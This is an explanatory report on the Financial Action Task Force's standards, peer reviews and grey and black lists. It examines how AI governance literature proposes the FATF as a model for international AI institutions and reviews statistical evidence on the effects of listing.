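# The Financial Action Task Force in Comparative Studies of International AI Institutions

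## How the FATF works and how it differs from the IAEA, ICAO, IPCC and CERN

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an informal intergovernmental body in Paris. It sets standards against money laundering (hiding the criminal origin of money) and the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It has no founding treaty and cannot fine anyone, but it publishes lists of countries whose defences fall short. Governments and banks elsewhere then treat those countries with more caution. Since 2023, people who study how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) internationally have cited the FATF as one of several possible models.

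The search for institutional models gathered pace in May 2023, when three OpenAI founders, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, called for an international authority over "superintelligence", their term for AI far more capable than today's. *Governance of superintelligence* argued that stopping the technology would require something close to worldwide surveillance and might still fail. It proposed an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. According to a passage quoted in the International Business Times article *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*, the authority would cover any project above a set level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, demand audits and limit deployment.

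In response, others proposed different models: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which writes the rules of civil aviation; the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate research for governments; and CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of mostly European states jointly funds. Each proposal is an institutional analogy, a claim that an existing international body shows how a new one for AI could work. The FATF came into the discussion as a model for putting pressure on governments that regulate badly.

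### From a G7 summit to forty Recommendations

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, created the FATF at its Paris summit in July 1989 in response to the laundering of drug money. *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), the FATF's own history, cites a United Nations estimate that drug trafficking brought in $300 billion in 1987, and describes how the proceeds disappeared into the financial system as soon as they crossed a border. The G7's *Paris Economic Summit* declaration (1989), issued as the summit closed on 16 July, set up the task force and gave it until the following April to make recommendations, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Summit Stresses Ecological Threat*. The task force met the deadline. According to Hansard (1990), the parliamentary record, John Major, then Britain's finance minister, told Parliament on 19 April 1990 that its report was out that day,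 and credited experts from 15 countries and from the European Commission, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and other bodies. The 15 countries and the Commission were the FATF's first members.

The result was the forty Recommendations, a single set of legal, regulatory and practical measures for detecting, preventing and punishing money laundering. Under the present version, countries should, among other things, make laundering a crime, require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and find out who really owns companies. The Recommendations are soft law, meaning that states agree to follow them but are not legally bound to do so.

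The FATF can revise its standards quickly because it has no treaty to amend, but countries are slower to comply. It added terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012, and rules for virtual assets such as cryptocurrency in 2019. After its June 2026 plenary, the FATF (2026) announced a seventh progress report on the virtual-asset rules. In October it ordered a special review of the places where virtual-asset business matters most. The Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒, in *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026), reported that countries still differ widely in how they license crypto firms, and that the FATF will publish the review's results in June and October 2027. The results will come eight years after the standard, a delay that matters for proposals to use the FATF as a quick route to rules for a fast-moving technology.

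### From mutual evaluation to the lists

In 1991 the FATF began to monitor whether its members did what they had agreed to do. Members assessed themselves at first. The FATF then moved to mutual evaluation, a peer review in which assessors from other countries and bodies grade a country separately on technical compliance and effectiveness. Technical compliance is whether the country has the laws and institutions that each Recommendation calls for. Effectiveness is what those laws achieve in investigations, convictions and confiscated money, so a country with model laws can still get poor grades for it.

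The assessors visit the country, draft a report and take it to the plenary, the meeting of all members, held three times a year, that makes the FATF's decisions. Assessors visited the United States in March 2026, and two regional bodies, one for Asia and the Pacific and one for the Caribbean, joined the FATF in that evaluation. The new round of evaluations puts more weight on results. The FATF (2025) adopted the first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025, and those on Canada and Türkiye followed in June 2026. Each country in this round receives a list of key actions and has three years to carry them out.

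Poor results can lead to listing. The International Co-operation Review Group, an FATF committee, has run the present process since 2007. According to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, a country can come under review for poor results or for refusing to take part in a regional body. A regional "joint group" then drafts an action plan in consultation with the country and meets it three times a year to go over progress, according to Uganda's financial intelligence agency, the FIA (2025). If the deficiencies are serious and the government commits to fixing them by agreed dates, the FATF places the country under "increased monitoring", commonly known as the grey list.

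Monaco followed the usual course. In June 2024 it committed to a plan that included more requests to seize criminal assets abroad, better resources for its financial intelligence unit and stiffer penalties. FATF's *grey list* (2026), the statement of 19 June, found the plan substantially complete and called for a visit to verify that the reforms had begun and would last. On 30 October the FATF took Monaco off the list, together with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as Newsroom America reported in *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The Democratic Republic of the Congo had been on the list for four years. The removals cut the list from 22 jurisdictions to 18, including Kuwait, the British Virgin Islands, Haiti and Yemen.

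The FATF does not automatically take stronger action when a country misses a deadline. By June 2026, Haiti, on the grey list since 2021, and Cameroon, on it since 2023, had missed all their deadlines, and the FATF only encouraged them to continue their efforts. Vietnam has also missed all its deadlines, but in October the FATF warned it of unspecified next steps unless it made tangible progress by the next plenary. Members decide case by case, so they can make allowances for a state in crisis, but politics can also influence their decisions.

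The FATF's black list, formally a "call for action", is a step above the grey list. Finanssivalvonta's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, names Myanmar, Iran and North Korea as the three countries on the list after October's plenary. The FATF asks for enhanced due diligence for Myanmar, meaning closer checks on customers and payments, and for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. It asks states to end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks (the accounts through which banks make cross-border payments for one another), close those banks' branches and limit other dealings with the country. Iran has not completed most of its 2016 action plan.

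By October 2024, the FATF had reviewed 137 jurisdictions and publicly named 112, of which 85 had since made reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a web page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. These counts don't establish that listing caused the reforms, but researchers have studied that question statistically.

### Where the force comes from

The FATF's requests have legal effect only through national law. British law refers directly to the FATF's black list. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that firms in regulated sectors must apply enhanced due diligence to anyone established in a listed country, so when the FATF changes the list, those firms' duties change without a new vote in Parliament. The American approach is looser. The US Treasury's financial-crime agency tells banks to consider the FATF's position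 when they review their own policies.

The grey list is formally milder still. The FATF asks states only to take its findings into account when they judge risk. It does not ask for enhanced due diligence on grey-listed countries, and it warns against cutting off whole classes of customers. Governments can go further. Until 30 June 2026, Britain required enhanced due diligence for grey-listed countries as well.

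Larger institutions have also taken up the standards. The IMF and the World Bank began using the Recommendations in their own reviews of countries' financial systems in 2002, on a trial basis, and made this permanent in 2004. In March 2019 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2462. Marshall Billingslea, the FATF's president at the time, wrote in the FATF's history that the resolution legally bound states to criminalise every type of terrorist financing. It urges states to implement the Recommendations as a whole but does not oblige them to. Political scientists call overlapping institutions of this sort a regime complex.

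As of late 2026, the FATF has 38 member countries and territories, including the United States, China and India (FATF, 2026). The European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council are also members. Russia has been suspended since February 2023. Nine regional bodies extend the same standards and evaluations to more than 200 jurisdictions. Most of these have no seat of their own at the plenary, where their regional body represents them as an associate member. The FATF has recently tried to involve them more directly. Jamaica and Nigeria attended in their own right in June 2026, and a new strategy group brings the regional chairs together with the president. The arrangement is still minilateral, in that a small group of chosen states makes rules that nearly every country has to follow.

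### The other four models

| Body | Legal basis | Membership | Main function | Who faces checks | What follows non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | No treaty; a mandate from ministers, open-ended since 2019 | 38 countries and territories, 2 regional organisations; over 200 jurisdictions in the wider network | Sets standards against illicit finance and assesses countries | States: their laws and results | Listing, then caution or countermeasures by other states |
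| IAEA | Treaty (its Statute, in force since 1957), plus safeguards agreements with states | About 180 states | Promotes peaceful nuclear energy; verifies that material stays out of weapons | States, through inspection of nuclear sites | Report to the UN Security Council; possible loss of assistance |
| ICAO | Treaty (Chicago Convention, 1944) | 193 states | Sets standards for civil aviation | States: their oversight of airlines and airports | Publication of serious safety concerns; other states may restrict flights |
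| IPCC | Decision of two UN bodies in 1988 | About 195 governments | Assesses climate research | Nobody | Nothing; it sets no rules |
| CERN | Treaty (its Convention, in force since 1954) | About 25 states, mostly European | Runs a shared physics laboratory | Nobody outside the laboratory | A member that breaks the Convention can lose its membership |

The IAEA and the FATF differ most in what they examine. An IAEA inspector counts and measures nuclear material at a particular plant and compares the result with what the state has declared. FATF assessors infer whether a government supervises its banks properly from laws, case files, statistics and interviews, but they do not audit individual banks. OpenAI's founders wanted an authority that could inspect AI systems directly, which the FATF's procedures would not provide.

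ICAO resembles the FATF more closely. Both audit national regulators, leave the regulators to oversee companies, and rely on other states to act on the findings. The United States and the European Union, for example, restrict airlines from countries whose safety oversight they judge inadequate. But ICAO works under a treaty that almost every state has joined, whereas the FATF began with 16 members and brought in other countries later. The FATF's history appeals to people who doubt that a treaty on AI could be agreed in time.

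The IPCC and CERN have little to do with compliance. An "IPCC for AI" would tell governments what researchers know about the technology, and a "CERN for AI" would pool money and talent in one laboratory. Either could exist alongside a body like the FATF, so they compete with it less than the usual lists of models suggest.

### What an institutional analogy must show

An analogy with the FATF requires a similar problem. Money launderers engage in regulatory arbitrage, moving their activity to countries with laxer supervision. One country's neglect therefore harms others, and each government can reduce the harm by regulating firms on its own territory. Advocates of applying the FATF model to AI would have to show that danger also concentrates in lightly regulated places and that outside assessors could tell good regulation from bad. If the danger comes mostly from a few developers in one or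 two powerful countries, reviewing the regulators of 200 jurisdictions would miss most of it.

A similar scheme for AI would also need a comparable source of pressure. FATF listing hurts because countries need access to foreign banks, and the FATF's members control the main financial centres. Landing rights play a similar role in aviation. For AI, the pressure could come from control over advanced chips, cloud computing or access to large markets, but whichever is used would have to be hard to replace and controlled by the states that run the scheme. Even pressure through banking access has limits. North Korea faces the FATF's harshest measures, yet in October 2026 the FATF noted that the country's links to the international financial system had grown.

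Lastly, states must be willing to use that pressure even when doing so harms their own interests. The FATF has grey-listed its own members, Türkiye from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025. But it has never listed a G7 country, and Russia, though suspended, is on neither the grey list nor the black list. This may be tolerable for money laundering, since much of the work is getting smaller financial centres to raise their standards. The most capable AI systems, however, come from companies in the United States and China. A FATF for AI would have to be willing to list those two countries, even though its lists would get most of their force from their cooperation.

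## Literature reviews and design papers: the FATF as a body that coordinates regulation

How far a FATF for AI would reach depends on whether its designers copy the FATF's standards, its peer reviews or its lists. Researchers who sort international bodies by function have to decide which of these matters most. Maas and Villalobos (2023) did so in *International AI Institutions*, a literature review that groups 49 proposals for new AI bodies under seven models. For each model, they collected the existing institutions that other writers commonly cite, 35 in all, and added 24 that they thought promising but neglected.

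| Model | What such a body does | Common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes what experts know about a problem | IPCC |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Helps governments agree on a response | G7, G20, climate conferences |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules | World Trade Organization, ICAO, IAEA, FATF |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Prevents dangerous or illegal products and activities | IAEA, Nuclear Suppliers Group |
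| Stabilization and emergency response | Limits the damage from shocks | Financial Stability Board |
| International joint research | Pools money and talent | CERN, International Space Station |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Shares a technology with those who lack it | Gavi (vaccines), the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank |

Maas and Villalobos name the FATF once in their running text, under coordination, alongside ICAO, the IAEA and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. They do not include it among their examples of enforcement, of which the IAEA is the most prominent.

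### Coordination or enforcement?

The coordination model is broad enough to include the FATF. Such bodies may write detailed rules, help states apply them or certify that countries comply, and Maas and Villalobos add that some also monitor and enforce. But the FATF also fits their enforcement model, which they define by its purpose of preventing a dangerous or illegal technology, product or activity. Money laundering is an illegal activity. Their enforcement methods include monitoring, which the FATF does through mutual evaluation. Listing non-compliant countries then gives them a stronger reason to comply.

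The review lists both the IAEA and the proposed Advanced AI Governance Organization under both models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed the latter with the FATF as one of its precedents. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026), a paper on AI in financial surveillance, describes the same mixture in legal terms, noting that the FATF's Recommendations are soft law but that its evaluations and monitoring strongly influence national reforms.

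Because of this label, readers who consult the taxonomy for ways to enforce AI rules could miss the FATF, which puts pressure on governments without a treaty and without inspecting companies. Under enforcement they will find nuclear inspectors, arms-control treaties and export-control groups. Maas and Villalobos do recommend research on "integrated regulator" institutions, hybrids that would combine coordination with monitoring and verification, and the FATF already comes close to that description.

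### Which objections the FATF answers

Maas and Villalobos also collected criticisms of coordinating bodies, including one from Castel and Castel that international conventions are hard to monitor. Mutual evaluation addresses this problem well because it needs no convention.

Ho and colleagues raised three more objections to their own proposal. One is that international standard-setting is slow, while AI changes fast. The FATF solves only part of this problem, as the slow uptake of its virtual-asset rules shows.

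States may also see little reason to join. The FATF's record is most useful here, because listing gives even non-members a reason to follow its standards.

The third objection concerns scope. An AI body would have to decide which systems are dangerous enough to regulate, and Ho and colleagues observed that the frontier models of one year are outdated and widely available the next. Regulators would therefore have to keep revising a technical threshold. The FATF's experience is little help with this because, although it has widened its remit several times, its members could always name the crime or type of asset they were adding.

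Another difficulty is political. Von Ingersleben, whom Maas and Villalobos also cite, noted that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, but governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones. An AI club that started with like-minded states, as the FATF did, would at first leave out some of the countries whose companies matter most.

The taxonomy's counts show which institutions writers often mention. They are not evidence that the FATF works, since a popular example may be a poor model. Maas and Villalobos left effectiveness to later research, but cited studies finding that many treaties miss their stated aims and that states evade obligations while technically complying with them. They also found that most of the AI proposals were vague about the features a new institution would need.

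### Halfway between self-reporting and inspection

Ho and colleagues, who came from universities and companies including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, began by asking which tasks AI governance might require at the international level. They grouped those tasks under four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would resemble the IPCC, and an AI Safety Project would resemble CERN. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology. The Advanced AI Governance Organization, for which they cite the FATF, ICAO and the IAEA, would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.

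They cite the FATF as a precedent for both international standards and monitoring. They argue that standards spare national regulators the work of devising their own and put pressure on governments that lag behind. The monitoring methods they describe range from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, to detecting and inspecting large data centres, which partly resembles the IAEA's inspection of nuclear sites. The FATF, ICAO and the IMO fall between these, since they check whether countries have adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. More intrusive monitoring is harder to agree on.

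Ho and colleagues say little about why countries comply. They write that many states outside the FATF's full membership adopt its standards because they see this as in their own interest, citing one source. This explanation doesn't distinguish governments that want clean banks from those that fear the grey list. For AI, they suggest substitutes for the threat of losing access to banks. Access to advanced AI or computing power could depend on participation, and states could restrict AI imports from countries without a certificate.

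They also warn that a club makes decisions more easily but may struggle to enlist other countries later. The FATF overcame this difficulty partly through its members' financial weight.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, developed the idea of import restrictions into a full design. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify that a country's regulation meets an international standard. Under this approach, called jurisdictional certification, the country's own regulator would oversee companies. The scheme covers all AI except systems that states build for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence.

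The design draws on three existing bodies. It takes from ICAO the link between audits of national regulators and access to foreign markets. The IMO similarly audits states, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short. The design takes its test of results from the FATF. The IAIO would check whether a country had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them, much as the FATF judges effectiveness against 11 "immediate outcomes".

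As a first sketch of the standards, Trager and colleagues suggest that national regulators license three things:

- models trained with more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic)
- the companies that train models on a large scale
- data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips

The operations threshold would need regular adjustment as training methods improve. Keeping the regulators national is meant to protect security, since international inspectors could leak what they learned about how the best systems work. Small states without the expertise to monitor companies could ask the IAIO to do it for them.

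The pressure would come from conditional market access. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and they could also refuse to sell that country specialised chips. The IAIO could make these trade laws a condition of certification, so a state that failed to enforce them would risk losing its own certificate. This would make punishing violators the default, whereas governments usually have to muster the will to do it. Trager and colleagues concede that such a strict agreement would be harder to launch, and that it could collapse if a few large markets left.

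They would accept starting with a small group of states, which would be faster and make it easier to share sensitive information. The drawback would be less legitimacy, and probably less compliance, among the states left outside.

In a footnote, Trager and colleagues describe the FATF's lists as its version of certification, though the resemblance is loose. A country is in good standing with the FATF until the plenary lists it, whereas the IAIO's members would restrict trade with a country until it was certified. Certification therefore puts the burden of proof on the country. It also requires a lot of work at the start, because the IAIO would have to assess every participant before the trade rules could fairly take effect.

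Trager and colleagues cite FATF figures as evidence that such regimes can succeed. In 2022, 76% of countries complied with the forty Recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. They add in a note that trends in money laundering, and so the FATF's effectiveness, are inherently hard to assess. This caveat weakens the evidence considerably, because the percentages measure compliance with rules, while the IAIO aims to prevent harm. Their aviation figures do measure harm. Accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous rise in passengers, though better aircraft surely explain part of the decline.

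The three studies from 2023 are also not fully independent, and their similar use of the FATF reflects the thinking of one overlapping group. Trager, Carnegie and Ho worked on both design papers, and Villalobos co-wrote the certification paper and the literature review.

### An invented case

Suppose a country called Velia has copied the international standard into its law. It has one large data centre, with 1,000 advanced chips, and a regulator with four employees. The regulator has approved every application it has received, including one for a model that nobody had tested for dangerous abilities. The IAIO's assessors are satisfied with the law but not with the regulator, so they refuse to certify Velia.

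Under the members' trade laws, the Velian company can no longer sell its model to hospitals in member states. The ban applies throughout the supply chain, so a carmaker in a certified country that built the model into its driver-assistance software has to replace it. Chip exporters in member states stop deliveries, so Velia cannot expand its data centre or replace chips that fail. Its government can hire more inspectors and apply again, or ask the IAIO to monitor Velian companies on its behalf.

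Meanwhile, the existing chips keep running. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the data centre performs 4 × 10¹⁷ and reaches the licensing threshold of 10²⁴ in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Velia could keep training a model of that size every month. The company could also post its model online, where anyone in a member state could download it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect that export-control rules would have to change.

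### Who would play the banks' part?

If Velia's failing had been in its banking laws and the FATF had grey-listed it, much of the pressure would have come from private banks, without any government having to ban anything. A bank in London or Singapore might ask Velian customers for more documents, charge them more, or close their accounts because the business no longer justified the risk. Banks can do this because payments pass through them, and they have a motive because their supervisors can fine them. Each bank decides for itself, so the pressure needs no diplomatic agreement, but it also falls on honest customers.

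In the IAIO scheme, customs and export-control offices take the place of the banks. Governments can target this pressure more precisely than banks can, but they must be willing to hurt their own importers and chip makers. The scheme requires members to write the restrictions into law, to try to make governments react as automatically as banks do. British law already gives the FATF's black list automatic effect.

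Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are the nearest private counterpart to banks. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares the two because both are intermediaries for a regulated activity. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of technical ways to control AI hardware, Heim and colleagues also suggested the FATF as a possible model for coordinating oversight of computing power without a formal treaty.

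*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems once they are in use, examined the platforms of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All four can already trace requests to customer accounts, to varying degrees, but this is less than the full identity checks that financial regulators require.

The comparison is imperfect, however. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that an organisation that owns its chips needs no cloud company, and Velia's data centre could be such a case. Customers can also divide their work among several providers, just as launderers split deposits to stay below reporting thresholds. The same review cites a RAND model of this tactic, in which the developers of the language model BLOOM could in theory have disguised its training, which took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 separate runs of 10²² each. Chip makers would be an even weaker substitute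 for banks, because they see only the initial sale, while a bank sees every payment.

Cloud companies would also need the same motive as banks to turn customers away. Unless a regulator can fine them for careless dealings with an uncertified country, they would only lose revenue by doing so. Because a small number of countries host most of the industry, as Ho and colleagues note, a refusal to serve Velia would look like the policy of those countries' governments. Commercial reasons are more believable when hundreds of banks in dozens of countries become cautious.

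### Other placements in 2025 and 2026

Both 2026 reviews place the FATF differently from Maas and Villalobos. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* proposes that states build three layers of governance in sequence. In the first, modelled on the FATF, countries adopt similar domestic rules with tools that are mostly available already, such as licences for computing power and identity checks at cloud companies. The second consists of export controls and chip tracking between rival states. The third, modelled on the IAEA, is a treaty with inspections, which depends on technology that may take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy.

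*Beyond Training* borrows a different part of the FATF's system, banks' monitoring of payments. AI in use consists of vast numbers of small requests spread across many providers, so the review draws analogies from finance, drug-safety monitoring and aviation incident reporting, and considers arms control less suitable. The lessons it takes from finance are that identity checks are feasible on a very large scale, that regulators can update reporting thresholds without fixing them in law, and that only international coordination contains evasion.

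Despite the last lesson, it finds the financial analogy most useful for domestic regulation and commercial platforms' rules. It rates customer identification as a central tool in those two settings and a supporting one in agreements between states. The ratings in both reviews are judgements of fit, and neither review tests how any of these arrangements would perform.

The FATF gets less attention in other works. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists financial standard-setters as a group among precedents that include ICAO, the IPCC and CERN. Microsoft's *Global Governance* sorts institutions partly by industry and puts the FATF in a chapter with three other financial bodies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) still uses the seven models of 2023, but takes the IAEA as its example of enforcement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives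 an "IAEA for AI" the job of harmonising national AI rules, for which Maas and Villalobos cite the FATF.

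## Specialists' case studies and statistical research on FATF listing

The design papers of 2023 offered little evidence that the FATF changes how governments behave. Specialists in international organisations have studied that question for years, and in October 2023 Microsoft invited some of them to a workshop on AI at its Redmond campus. Microsoft then commissioned a chapter from each expert and published the collection in 2024 as *Global Governance: Goals and Lessons for AI*. It contains case studies of ICAO, CERN, the IAEA, the IPCC and the financial bodies, and a chapter comparing them.

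Microsoft develops AI and sells computing power, so it has a stake in the rules an international AI body would make. Microsoft wrote the opening chapter, which proposes that governments license providers of computing power and require them to report very large users. Those rules would bind Microsoft but could burden smaller competitors more. The specialists wrote under their own names, and the chapter on finance openly criticizes the bodies it describes.

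Microsoft concluded that the choice of institution matters less than the choice of functions. It names four functions: managing global risks, setting standards and getting countries to apply them, building scientific consensus, and widening access to technology. Its table of existing bodies lists the FATF under standards and the consequences of breaking them. ICAO, the IAEA, the Basel Committee (which sets international rules for banks' capital) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis to watch for threats to the financial system, are also listed there. The table lists only the IAEA and the FSB under managing global risks.

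Microsoft's reason is that the 2008 crisis happened even though the Basel and FATF standards were already in place. This is a little unfair to the FATF, whose standards deal with crime, not bank solvency. But a body that checks each country against fixed standards every several years is poorly placed to spot new dangers, and an AI body would need someone to spot them.

### Morse's comparison

Julia Morse, a political scientist and former FBI analyst, wrote the comparative chapter. She uses a theory by Robert Keohane, another political scientist, that states create international organisations to spread information, discourage rule-breaking and make cooperation easier.

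Morse argues that the FATF benefits from its lack of legal force, because states are more willing to revise standards and submit to close monitoring when neither is legally binding. The IAEA, by contrast, obtained its intrusive inspections by offering states nuclear technology they could not otherwise get, at a time when American and Soviet interests happened to align. Like Trager and colleagues, Morse warns that a small group of states has to work harder to be seen as legitimate.

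The FATF penalises rule-breaking through its lists, and Morse calls the resulting pressure from foreign banks "extremely effective". She adds that an organisation can leave enforcement to outsiders only if they have clear reasons to punish violators, a condition that matters for AI. FATF officials also meet regularly and evaluate one another's countries, which makes cooperation easier because they know whom to call. Morse warns that such networks can become clubs that keep knowledge in rich countries.

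Her first lesson for AI is to decide what problem the new body should solve. If states do not yet agree that AI is dangerous, they need something like the IPCC. If they agree on the risks and good practice would be enough, a standard-setter like the Basel Committee might do. The FATF and ICAO are useful models when states expect some countries to ignore the standards.

Morse also argues that powerful states have to lead in starting a new body, as the United States did for the IAEA, ICAO and the FATF. In her view, they should begin with a narrow subject on which rivals agree, such as preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons, and may want to leave military AI for later. They need not settle every definition first, since governments have negotiated 13 international agreements on particular kinds of terrorism without agreeing on a definition of terrorism. She advises against judging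 a body by its legal status, and expects that any new one will have to fit in among more than 400 existing organisations, some of which could endorse its standards.

These lessons are sensible, but the comparison can't establish which features made the five organisations work. Microsoft chose organisations that people were already recommending as models for AI governance, so the sample has no failed informal club to compare with the FATF.

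### Skinner's doubts

Christina Parajon Skinner, a legal scholar, covers the FATF together with the Bank for International Settlements and two bodies it hosts, the Basel Committee and the FSB. She says their purposes are to limit regulatory arbitrage by harmonising basic rules, share information so that national regulators have fewer blind spots, build working relationships that help in a crisis, and put pressure on laggards through peer review and public naming.

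She explains that countries' circumstances differ so much that the FATF had to offer flexibility to get them to take part. Under its risk-based approach, each country and its firms identify their risks and concentrate their resources on the highest. This suits a problem that differs between a banking centre and a cash economy. It also relies on governments to recognise their own risks, which would be hard for an AI regulator that cannot test models.

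Skinner mainly criticizes these bodies for lacking political accountability. Unelected officials agree on standards among themselves, and the standards often become national law. In the United States, an agency must still put them through the usual public rule-making, but the substance may already be settled by then. The public also struggles to find out who sits in the working groups, which makes it easier for special interests to capture these groups. She adds that the system sometimes distorts outcomes within countries, though she gives no example involving the FATF. She expects stricter standards to attract more of these objections.

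That is a serious problem for AI proposals that favour the FATF because it can act without a treaty. This informality saves time at the start but leaves the rules with less political support later. Skinner introduces her chapter as a source of lessons and cautionary tales for AI safety standards, but her conclusion deals only with finance, so readers have to apply it to AI themselves.

Skinner is also less positive about the FATF's record than Microsoft, her publisher, whose overview calls FATF peer review "nimble and effective" at getting countries to adopt standards. She writes that the FATF has historically had more trouble than the Basel Committee in securing widespread compliance. She explains that money laundering occurs in far more places than just those with large international banks, and many governments in those places lack the capacity or the will to enforce the rules.

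Both can be right, because a country can adopt a standard and then fail to apply it. But Microsoft overstates the contrast between the FATF's intensive monitoring and the Basel Committee's reliance on expectations and reputation. According to Skinner, the Basel Committee also sends teams to assess its members and publishes grades. Its task is easier because its members come from only 28 jurisdictions. Setting rules for the few countries that train the most capable AI would resemble the Basel Committee's task, while setting rules for everyone who uses or copies those systems would resemble the FATF's.

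### Do countries change their laws?

Morse's confidence in listing comes from her own research. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she argued that the FATF's lists work through "market enforcement", in which banks treat a listing as a sign of risk and move money out of the country, making it costly for the government to leave its laws as they are. She found that listing significantly increased the number of states that criminalized terrorist financing.

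In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center about her book on the subject, Morse said that fewer than 10 countries had such laws in 2001, about 20 had strong ones in 2009, and more than 100 did some six years later. The FATF began its current style of listing in February 2010, so the timing fits her explanation. The attacks of September 2001 explain the increase less well, because the laws that countries passed soon afterwards had large gaps.

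Fines give banks a reason to take notice, and they came to nearly $2 billion in 2021, she said. Banks that must look harder at risky customers need a way to identify them, and the list is easy to add to a risk model. Banks in a listed country then lobby their government to regulate them more strictly so that the FATF will remove the country from the list. In the Philippines, companies that handle remittances from workers abroad did the same.

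Her cases also show how hard it is to isolate the effect of a listing. Foreign bank lending to the Philippines hardly changed when the FATF first listed the country, but fell steeply once the FATF threatened a more serious listing. Türkiye faced possible suspension from the FATF as well as listing, and only members can be suspended. Countries may also reform to avoid being listed, so comparing listed and unlisted countries could understate the lists' influence.

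### Does money stay away?

If market enforcement works as Morse describes, listing should reduce the money that flows into a country. She estimated that listing cut lending by foreign banks by about 15%. According to Kida and Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), her analysis covered 39 countries between 2010 and 2015, only 10 of which the FATF had listed.

In an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold looked at all types of capital. Their main analysis used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, including 28 that the FATF had grey-listed. The effect of listing is hard to isolate because the FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which investors may avoid anyway. Global interest rates, credit ratings and many other factors also affect investment. Counting transformations and combinations, Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 possible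 control variables, far too many for an ordinary regression.

They chose among them with lasso, a machine-learning method that finds the coefficients β that minimise

(1/n) Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ′β)² + λ Σ|βⱼ|

The first term is the average squared error in predicting capital inflows, y, from the controls, x. The second is a penalty that grows with the size of the coefficients, so the coefficients of variables that add little to the prediction drop to zero. A larger λ makes the selection stricter. Kida and Paetzold ran the selection twice, once for variables that predict inflows and once for variables that predict grey-listing. They then put both sets into an ordinary regression with the listing. The second selection guards against leaving out a factor that makes a country both likely to be listed and unattractive to investors.

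Kida and Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP in the period around a grey-listing, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3% to 3.6%. The estimated total fall was 4.8% when the period covered one quarter on either side of the announcement, and 8.2% when it covered four. Quarters near a listing made up only 0.7% of the data. The results were similar when they resampled the data to raise that share, although resampling adds no new cases.

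Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned whether markets enforce the lists at all. In the finished study (2024), they repeated Morse's analysis and found that missing data had reduced it to 656 quarterly observations from ten countries. Dropping the control variables changed the result very little and let them use 2,680 observations. With this larger sample, the estimated fall in bank lending shrank to less than 3% and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no consistent loss of portfolio investment, direct investment or World Bank aid.

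They also used a newer method designed to address the bias that can arise in the usual regression when countries join the list at different times. Its 95% interval for quarterly bank lending runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, which is too wide to rule out Morse's 15%. The simpler regression with the larger sample is precise enough to rule it out, but it has no controls.

Case-Ruchala and Nance expected listing to have a small effect, partly because of interviews with compliance specialists. Banks consult dozens or even hundreds of lists, and many buy detailed profiles of individual customers, which are much more precise than a list of countries. A questionnaire that major banks use to vet one another has more than 100 questions, none of them about the FATF's lists. Case-Ruchala and Nance think governments comply because they believe listing will hurt, whether or not it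 does.

The newest evidence again favours a real but smaller effect. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) studied 86 countries, 45 of which the FATF had grey-listed. Like Kida and Paetzold, they used machine learning to choose controls, and found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They then tested whether inflows changed suddenly when the FATF published its decision, which would suggest that the listing itself had an effect beyond what investors already knew about the country. Inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This second test assumes that nothing else important changed at the same time, which is hard to guarantee with quarterly data.

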